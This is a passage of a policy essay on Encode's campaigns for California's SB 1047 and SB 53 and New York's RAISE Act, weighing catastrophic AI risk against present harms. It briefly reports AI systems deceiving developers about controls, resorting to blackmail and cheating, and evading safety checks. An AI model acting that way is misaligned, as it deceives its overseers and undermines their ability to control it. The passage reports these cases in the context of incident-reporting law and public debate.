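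One reply is that some mistakes leave no chance to learn. Lawmakers can still regulate social media, even if they do so late, but they can't undo an epidemic. This is a good reason to act early on catastrophic risk if the risk is large enough to justify the cost. The history of social media doesn't show how large that risk is. Revanur and George did have some relevant evidence. OpenAI had just rated a new system as a "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its predecessor. That was a company's judgement of its own product, but it was at least about what AI could do.

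Their comparison with car safety has a similar weakness. They pointed out that manufacturers tested the first electric cars thoroughly because batteries can explode. But engineers knew how batteries fail, while people still dispute whether and how an AI system would escape control.

The example of social media works best for chatbots aimed at young people, because the products, companies and incentives are similar. In the interview about AI 2030, Billen blamed social-media companies for promoting whatever keeps people on their platforms. He also complained that Snapchat had pinned its AI bot to the top of the app with no easy way to remove it. But these are arguments about a present harm, not about catastrophic risk.

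### Does it matter that the young will live longest with AI?

AI 2030 says that young people have "the greatest stake in what happens next". Revanur similarly told TIME that her generation would inherit the technology's effects. This argument connects present harms to catastrophic risk because both could fall within one lifetime. A sixteen-year-old may face deepfakes at school this year and an automated hiring tool in five years, and could still be alive when much more powerful systems arrive.

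1. People who will live longest with the results of a decision should have a say in it.
2. Young people will live longest with the results of AI policy, both the early and the late ones.
3. So young people should have a say in AI policy, on present harms and on catastrophic risk.

The conclusion is reasonable but modest. Having a large stake in the future doesn't make anyone better at predicting it, and young people who agree that they deserve a say may want opposite things. In 2023, when other young activists were campaigning for federal bills on children's online safety, Sarah Philips of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future objected to treating young people as a "monolith", since many of those she worked with feared that the bills would restrict speech. When an interviewer asked about young people's main worries over AI, Billen began with deepfakes and disinformation, then listed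 autonomous weapons, jobs and careers. Those answers give some support to a broad platform like AI 2030, but hardly any to making catastrophic risk the first priority.

Age is also a poor guide to who suffers most from AI now. DAIR's examples included migrants subject to "digital border walls", gig workers, and people traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce. Some of them are young, but that isn't why they are harmed. If having longer to live gives someone a greater claim, people who aren't yet born would seem to have the greatest claim of all. Taken that far, the argument leads towards longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, which DAIR called "a dangerous ideology". Encode's campaigners can reasonably stop well short of that, because they need only a modest version of the argument to ask for seats on advisory boards, as they did in May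 2023.

### Does talk of extinction distract from documented harms?

Everything so far assumes that one can work on catastrophic risk without setting back work on present harms. The licensing letter's claim that AI governance is "not zero-sum" depends on an argument of this kind:

1. Campaigning on catastrophic risk sets back AI justice only if it takes attention, time or money away from present harms.
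2. It doesn't take them away.
3. So a group can campaign on both without damaging either.

DAIR rejected both premises. Its reply to the pause letter warned that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", which contradicts the second. DAIR also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the people who build AI to the machines. This shift would be a harm even if people had unlimited attention. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the reply, was still arguing in May 2026 that companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to her BBC comments reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

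*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* accepts part of this, pointing out that talk of extinction can help AI companies recruit staff, attract investment and influence regulation, whether or not the risk is real. But a company may welcome such talk and still oppose a law based on it. The Guardian reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047.

### What the survey experiments found

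Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether existential risk narratives distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Studies 1 and 3 had 3,000 and 4,800 American participants, and Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The researchers recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

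Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

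| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without making them less worried about immediate harms, except in Study 2, where worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. That fall narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and didn't recur in Study 3, whose reported p-value implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. All groups in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

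This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but it measures the effect of reading five headlines once. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. One forum post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the claim is often about institutions. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for example, describes resources and regulation shifting towards theoretical dangers. Legislators have limited time and donors have limited money, so they must choose between risks, whereas participants could give every risk in the table a high score. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

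A separate finding gives campaigners a practical reason to keep present harms in their message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while closer worries, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, do more to raise concern about AI. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public opinion, so they have both professional experience of the problem and a stake in it.

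### Researchers, legislators and donors

The evidence about attention is strongest for researchers. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their main subject. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7%. The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, so the number of ethics papers at least doubled. The growth of safety research did not shrink ethics research, but nobody can tell how much ethics research there would have been without it.

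Silva and Oduro also found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They see this as evidence that the field excludes harm to Black people from its idea of catastrophe. Part of the result follows from their method, because they assigned each paper only one main subject and classed discrimination under ethics. Still, safety papers could have mentioned race without being mainly about it, and almost none did. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the network around more than 6,000 papers and found that the two fields are also socially separate, with few links between them. That makes it less likely that money or talent for one will incidentally help the other.

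The best available evidence on legislators suggests that catastrophic risk isn't distracting them from present harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied the reports of AI committees in 18 American states. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appears in 48% of the research literature used for comparison. The committees instead put AI's benefits ahead of its risks and often treated the risks briefly. In those states, enthusiasm for AI competed for attention more than fear of extinction did. But committee reports don't show how legislatures schedule bills, and the study doesn't measure whether work on a frontier bill delays a bill on discrimination.

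Evidence about donors is thinner. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that $350 million to $600 million a year goes to AI in development contexts, most of it through about a dozen institutions, and reports that the McGovern Foundation committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations working on "AI for humanity". So donors do fund AI work for purposes other than catastrophic risk. But showing that catastrophic risk distracts donors would require evidence that they moved money to it from present harms, which these totals can't provide.

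Campaigners also have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk, and Revanur ranked the two during the SB 1047 campaign. Governor Newsom had just signed bills to protect performers' digital likenesses. In their op-ed, she and George said those bills were important but were "not designed to prevent the very serious risks that SB 1047 addresses".

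## What did Encode do and say in the campaign for SB 1047?

SB 1047 was much narrower than the federal licence Encode Justice had asked Congress for in October 2023. Wiener told legislators in June 2024 that people in the AI field had urged him to require licences for developers of powerful models, and that he had "politely said no" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). By then, Encode had been co-sponsoring his bill for four months.

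### What the bill would have required

The bill changed several times, but its main duties were in place by June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described them. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety protocol setting out the tests it would run and the conditions for shutting the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to check whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, and add reasonable safeguards. It couldn't have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2028.

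Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told the committee that such testing took weeks. He said it cost from hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars, or at most a few per cent of a $100 million training run. METR took no position on the bill.

Only the state's Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047. The fine would have been up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The Attorney General could also have sought damages for people harmed and a court order to shut the model down.

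Wiener told the committee that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, but according to the committee's analysis, the bill also allowed action over an imminent threat to public safety. He called the bill's liability "dramatically narrower" than what developers already faced under ordinary negligence law. When a colleague asked whether the bill would stop negligence lawsuits, he said no, so developers would have faced the new liability in addition to their existing liability.

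The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the law. Its other main part was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research on the safe use of large models and for use by start-ups, researchers and community groups. CalCompute had little to do with preventing catastrophes, and Wiener had not secured money to build it.

Some of the later arguments depend on amendments made to the bill in June. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the April version would have required developers to follow outside guidance, including that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Business groups objected that nobody yet knew what this guidance would be. Wiener accepted the June amendments, which required developers only to consider it.

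### What the three sponsors brought

The sponsors emphasized quite different things in their first public statements, which appeared in the February press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund talked about avoiding AI's "most severe risks" through practices that leading companies already followed. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market, and spent the rest of her statement on CalCompute. Revanur said the bill would protect "our generation and future generations" and called it incredible to see "youth input embedded" in it, but didn't say which parts came from young people.

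The hearings only partly matched the roles these statements suggested, in which the Action Fund supplied technical expertise, Economic Security California Action argued against concentrated corporate power, and Encode spoke for young people. Calvin fit the expert role in April, when he told senators about the pace of AI progress, the White House's concern over biological weapons, and the support of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But he didn't testify in June. Instead, Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security California Action, warned of AI that could knock out California's electric grid or cause another pandemic, and said these were "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may." Revanur spent most of her time that day on corporate power. Only two witnesses were allowed, so each sponsor probably had to cover more than its own speciality.

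### Revanur's two testimonies

Revanur was nineteen when she testified to the Senate's judiciary committee on 2 April. She said that society had failed to rein in social media, and that she had seen her peers "grow addicted to screens and be nudged to suicide", according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). She then described two new OpenAI products. Sora made realistic videos from a short text prompt, and Voice Engine could copy anyone's voice from a brief recording. She said she was scared that, as AI grew more capable, "the risks of severe harm could be compounding, too."

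Fake videos and copied voices were odd examples for this bill. Their obvious dangers are fraud, sexual deepfakes and political deception, which SB 1047 would not have covered unless they led to a disaster. The examples showed how quickly AI was improving, but better video doesn't show that a model is closer to helping someone make a weapon. Revanur left it to Wiener and Calvin to talk about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

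Her testimony probably didn't decide the vote. The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, had said before any witness spoke that he expected the bill to pass, and it passed without opposition. The full Senate later passed it 32 to 1.

On 18 June, before the Assembly's privacy committee, Revanur kept her introduction but replaced the social-media passage with an attack on the AI companies. She said they were racing to release powerful models "without regard for the large-scale risks" and that history showed industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. She accused big technology companies of "destructive fearmongering" and pointed out that they had already voluntarily promised to do much of what the bill required.

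That last argument is good, but if companies were already going to run the tests, the bill's main effect would have been to let someone take them to court if they didn't. Wiener thought this was the companies' real objection. Revanur's distrust of self-regulation was therefore a better argument for the bill than Sora, because it explained why a promise wasn't enough.

The campaign still used social media as an example. When a committee member asked what harm there was in waiting, Wiener himself cited social media and data privacy.

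In both testimonies, Revanur told legislators that she had founded her group in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose, but she didn't mention in either that she had done so to oppose a bail algorithm. Almost the only trace of that history was the word "equitable" in her description of Encode Justice as a movement for "safe, equitable AI".

### The letters from House Democrats

By July, investors and technology companies were fiercely opposing the bill. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he hadn't expected such a large counter-offensive, since "We really try to focus on what we think are super-reasonable issues". In August some Democratic members of Congress from California joined the opposition.

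Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She said the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that public safety and innovation were complementary goals.

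On 15 August, Lofgren and seven colleagues, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The bill cleared a key Assembly committee the same day, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. In their joint letter, the Democrats called for laws against immediate risks such as deepfakes and misinformation. On 19 August, after amendments they considered an improvement, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the bill still focused on "speculative misuse over demonstratable misuse (e.g., scams or nonconsensual pornography)".

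The House Democrats criticized SB 1047 for paying too little attention to documented harms, among other objections. They gave more space to the immature science of AI testing and to the fear that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. To prevent biological attacks, they proposed that the federal government instead control the physical materials and equipment an attacker would need.

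Their complaint about speculative harms overlapped with industry's. *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. But Lofgren and Eshoo also drew on ethics-oriented researchers, citing testimony by Emily Bender, a critic of the 2023 pause letter. The Guardian later reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed the bill, had been the first to publish the joint letter, and that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received more than $4 million in political contributions from the technology industry. This reporting is a reason to read their arguments closely, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

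### Gandhi's reply

The following week, Gandhi answered the eight signatories and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, who had issued her own statement against the bill. His open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*, addressed their objections one by one.

Gandhi told them that if they disliked state rules, they could pass a federal law overriding those rules. Congress had done little about data privacy or social media, and he considered the law against TikTok the one exception. His answer was fair to people who wanted Congress to act but had no bill close to passing.

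**The science of testing.** He responded to the claim that testing methods weren't ready by saying that society shouldn't wait for perfect information and that leading companies had already agreed to similar tests. But a company's promise to run tests doesn't show that the tests work. Painter, who ran none of the campaigns, had told legislators in June that many different approaches were still emerging. He also denied that the bill would force developers to follow NIST guidance that didn't exist. He was right about the version then before the Assembly, because Wiener had dropped that requirement in June.

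Gandhi explained that a developer who spent more than $10 million adapting someone else's open model would take over responsibility for its safety, and that the shutdown rule covered only copies the original developer controlled. This helps with large adaptations, but it doesn't address the case that most worried the bill's critics, in which somebody removes a model's safeguards for far less and the original developer stays responsible.

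Gandhi argued that companies would gain nothing by moving their headquarters out of California, because the bill would apply to any company doing business there. He also thought no sensible company would give up the world's fifth-largest economy. He didn't discuss the counterexample in Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which was that Meta had just held back an advanced model from Europe, an even bigger market, because of European rules.

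**Present harms.** Gandhi conceded that the signatories were "correct that SB 1047 does not address" deepfakes and misinformation, and wrote that those risks needed laws too. But he rejected the choice between short-term and long-term risk. He wanted a "both/and" approach, and listed Encode Justice's work on sexual deepfakes, civil liberties and AI in warfare as proof that the group meant it.

This answers the complaint that SB 1047 left things out, since no bill covers everything. Wiener had said the same to Goldman in July, when he mentioned other California bills on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. But Lofgren had also argued that there was plenty of evidence for discrimination and very little for mass casualties, and one can believe that while agreeing that legislators can do two things at once.

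Gandhi offered some evidence. He wrote that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", and that researchers had modified GPT-4 to do some rudimentary website hacking. The first claim is hard to reconcile with what Kagan had told the Assembly for a fellow sponsor two months earlier, that current models did not pose such risks. Gandhi's claim that there were warning signs about the next generation of models was better supported. He did not address the Democrats' most practical alternative, which was to control the physical ingredients of weapons.

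He finished by citing a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill. The Guardian reported that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or run the statewide polls on it. When one of these pollsters let an opponent help choose the arguments against the bill, support was 62%.

### The case to the public and to the governor

The same month, Gandhi wrote an opinion article for CalMatters, *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*. He warned of bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and wrote, "These aren't science fiction scenarios." Most of the article was about the bill's opponents. He accused Google and Meta of promising safety on the world stage and then lobbying against a law that would hold them to that promise. He was harsher about "effective accelerationists", people in Silicon Valley who want AI to develop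 as fast as possible.

He ended with language closer to that of AI justice than anything in Revanur's testimony, warning that without rules, AI's harms would fall "disproportionately on the shoulders of vulnerable groups and young people like me." SB 1047 would have done little about that disparity. Although a pandemic might well hurt the poor most, the bill dealt with the size of a disaster, not how its harms were distributed.

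In September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, Revanur and Jason George made the last appeal to him. George sat on the national board of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and had helped negotiate the AI terms of its contract, which made him a useful partner because Newsom had just signed two bills protecting performers. Besides making the comparisons with social media and car safety, he and Revanur reminded Newsom that California had led the country on data privacy and vehicle emissions, and told him that the decision would matter to his legacy. They also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called companies' threats to leave the state "theater".

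The table counts the sentences in each text that name a theme. "Present harms" means harms from AI itself, so harms from social media have their own column. "Corporate power" covers sentences that describe technology companies as too powerful, untrustworthy or resistant to rules. A sentence can count under more than one theme. Some sentences were hard to classify, so differences of one or two mean little.

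| Text (2024) | Audience | Present harms | Catastrophic harms | Corporate power | Youth | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revanur, 2 April | State senators | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Revanur, 18 June | Assembly members | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gandhi's article, August | The public | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gandhi's reply, August | House Democrats | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Revanur and George, September | Governor Newsom | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

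Gandhi's reply is several times as long as either testimony, so comparisons within a row are easier than comparisons between rows. Revanur talked to legislators mainly about young people and companies. Nearly all the sentences on present harms were addressed to the House Democrats, because they had raised the subject. The emphasis with Newsom was on catastrophe and the companies' behaviour, with almost no mention of youth, perhaps partly because George is not young.

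Encode used little justice language even in its early texts, so there was no clear decline as the vote approached. Gandhi's line about vulnerable groups came in August, later than both testimonies, and his reply the same month had more about present harms than the other four texts together. But neither that reply nor the final appeal mentions equity or vulnerable groups, and none of the five texts mentions racial bias. The texts had two main writers and a different audience each time, so they can't show whether Encode's priorities were changing or its writers were choosing what might persuade each reader.

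### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced the veto together with the 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes, misinformation and the protection of children and workers. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the bills he had received on such subjects as responses to "current, rapidly evolving risks", but wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation about threats that could emerge".

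The governor's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could also be dangerous. He also said it didn't consider whether a system was making critical decisions or being used in a high-risk setting. This point was similar to Encode Justice's argument in 2020 about bail algorithms, which are small systems that help make critical decisions. The 2023 licensing plan, which had rules for high-risk uses, would have met much of his objection.

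A broader bill probably would not have won Newsom over, though. The companies and investors who had fought SB 1047 were unlikely to welcome rules for many more systems, and a law that covers too little is usually a reason to add another one. The Guardian's article attributed the veto to industry pressure and Pelosi's intervention. Its evidence is circumstantial, but if it is right, different arguments from Encode would not have made much difference. Lofgren's objection was more consistent. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she praised the decision and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

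The veto also exposed a weakness in Encode's "both/and" argument, which held that present harms and catastrophic risk each needed their own laws. Newsom could accept the argument about present harms and point to the 17 bills he had signed while vetoing SB 1047. He ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risk the same day, so his objection was to the bill's way of regulating that risk. Gandhi's comment in The Guardian was about corporate power. He said ordinary people were outraged to hear that technology giants resisted simple measures against catastrophe, and he saw "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street."

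## What changed in the campaigns for SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

In January 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a much smaller bill that at first kept only SB 1047's protection for employees who report dangers and its CalCompute public computing cluster. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the committee received no opposition in time for its hearing. The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

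Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Nathan Calvin, who had testified for the Action Fund in 2024 and helped make the technical case for SB 1047, was Encode's general counsel and vice president of state affairs by July 2025.

### The governor's working group

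After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It didn't endorse any bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office.

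The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the expert group's main reasons. One was the history of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their products, so the experts wanted them to share their risk assessments with policymakers and outside researchers. They also recommended that companies report serious incidents and that independent evaluators check their safety practices. The experts pointed out that existing whistleblower protections mostly cover people who report lawbreaking, but a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

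On 9 July, Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announcing amendments based on these recommendations. The working group gave SB 53 a political advantage that SB 1047 lacked, because a second veto would have meant rejecting advice Newsom had asked for.

### Disclosure in place of liability

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its provision for damages. Wiener's office said the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI.

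Instead, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

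All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer about the controls on it in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

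Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that gives beginners real help with a biological weapon. Releasing such a model would then break the law, even if nobody is hurt. But a company that never made this promise could release the same model without violating SB 53, as long as it described its approach honestly. A company that did make the promise could also drop it later by publishing the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

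Holding companies to their own commitments is much weaker than banning dangerous releases, but it is easier to enforce. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable while specialists still disagreed about how to test for them. Under SB 53, a court only has to compare what a company did with what the company said it would do.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed a $10 million fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million. In *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Nolan (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered SB 53 "a step forward" but thought its penalties were weak. He also wanted technically sound third-party evaluations.

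### The cuts of September 2025

SB 53 included a requirement for independent audits until a few days before the final vote. In early September, after negotiations with Newsom's administration and others, Wiener accepted a long list of changes. The table compares the version the Assembly's privacy committee approved in July with the one that became law.

| | July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
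| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

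*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's staff also wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

The final whistleblower rule protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work, or an outside tester the company pays to look for dangers. Winshell (2025) criticised this narrowing in a second article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. But most staff remain unprotected if they report conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is the gap the working group had identified.

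### "Common-sense consensus"

Encode presented SB 53 as a bill that nearly everyone could accept. In its press release on the July amendments, Revanur said the bill reflected "a common-sense consensus on AI development", and Calvin said Californians did not have to choose between innovation and safety. The darker statements in the release came from the scientists Geoffrey Hinton, who warned that AI's risks "could threaten us all", and Yoshua Bengio, who described AI systems that had resorted to blackmail and cheating.

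Adam Billen made a similar argument on 11 September, when the Assembly committee heard the bill again. He called Encode's members "true believers in the positive potential of the technology" who saw AI following the same path as unregulated social media, according to the transcript in CalMatters. He spent much of his two minutes on how experts, companies and the governor's staff had shaped the final text. Using the same method of counting as for the 2024 texts, his testimony has two sentences about young people, two about the companies, one about social media and none about present or catastrophic harms. In both of her 2024 testimonies, Revanur said more about young people and at least mentioned catastrophe.

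The clearest change was in how Encode talked about AI companies. In 2024, Revanur cited the companies' voluntary promises to attack their opposition to SB 1047. In 2025, Encode cited the same promises to argue that SB 53 was fair to companies, because it would "level the playing field" between those that kept them and those that didn't. Gandhi, who had seen a "moral chasm" between Silicon Valley and ordinary people after the 2024 veto, called SB 53 "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole", according to Nolan's article.

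The bill explains much of this change. SB 53 required far less of companies than SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it, so campaigners had less to accuse the industry of. The moderate language was also not entirely new, since Gandhi was already calling Encode's positions "super-reasonable" in July 2024. Encode also kept some of its older arguments. Revanur repeated the one about her generation's stake in the future in *Tech bros hate this college student* (Chabria, 2025), a Los Angeles Times column from the week of the final votes.

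"Consensus" was an exaggeration, though. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill to the end. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still wanted more amendments, even after the September cuts removed several parts companies disliked most.

Billen also told the committee that the final changes brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. He had a point about incident reporting, where the amendments followed the experts' advice to combine required reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. But dropping the audits moved the bill away from the recommendations. The committee's staff wrote that the audit requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Billen was describing a compromise as an improvement, though he wasn't hiding the change, since the committee had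 the staff's analysis.

### How much access did Encode gain?

Lea-Ann Tratten, Encode's lobbyist in Sacramento, told Chabria that lawmakers had at first treated the group with a "who are you, you're nothing" attitude, but that it now had "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. She was partly assessing her own work. Encode had hired her in 2024, during the campaign for SB 1047, so professional lobbying was not new to the group.

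There is other evidence of access. Encode supplied one of the bill's two main witnesses, and in late August it brought 20 high-school and college students to Sacramento to talk to legislators about it. According to Chabria, some people in Sacramento called them "backpack kids". Earlier that summer, Encode had led five open letters against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. By its own count, the letters represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill. Encode claims to have been "instrumental" in this, but the ban had many other opponents and the claim is hard to check.

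The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so better access to legislators can't explain why only SB 53 became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 was much narrower and drew on his own experts' report, and his staff had negotiated the final text. Encode probably helped keep a coalition together behind the bill as it narrowed. Besides the child-safety and youth groups that joined late, the registered supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, a large service workers' union.

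### Encode and its allies in New York

In New York, the legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its sponsors also presented it as common sense. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked whether parents would let their child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The act required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

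Encode's documented part in the RAISE Act campaign is small. Billen gave Andrews a statement when the act passed, but there is no known memo, letter to Hochul or lobbying by the group in support of it. Encode may have worked on the act in private.

The best-documented youth and family campaign came at the end of the year, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. On 12 December, more than 150 parents sent her a letter asking her to sign the act as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published the letter.

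The parents combined present harms and catastrophic risk more directly than Encode had in Sacramento. They wrote that if a company discovered a "catastrophic failure mode", the act would stop it from releasing the model until it had fixed the problem. Their examples were models that encourage minors to harm themselves, help produce biological weapons or evade their own safety checks.

The first example doesn't fit the act well. The act's definition of critical harm requires mass casualties or very large damage, so a chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide would be extremely unlikely to meet it. Wiener had been more careful about the similar definition in SB 53. He told the Assembly committee that cases in which models had encouraged children to kill themselves "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The parents had a better argument for disclosure. They recalled that social-media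 companies had known about harms to young people and done nothing, and they didn't want AI companies to be able to keep dangerous failures secret.

Two days later the Buffalo News published an opinion article in which Matthew Steves and Kate Francke asked Hochul to hold AI companies to the same standards of accountability that the two of them faced as students. The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) reprinted part of the article but didn't mention any youth group behind it. In November, Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) had urged dancers and other cultural workers to support the act, partly to protect their creative work from theft, although the act's safety protocols deal with other dangers. Dance/NYC is an arts organisation, and no trade union campaign for the act is documented, so labour was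 less visible in New York than in California.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul initially wanted to replace the act with the exact wording of SB 53. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). On 19 December, she signed the text that the legislature had passed in June, under an agreement that legislators would amend it in the new year. They introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026.

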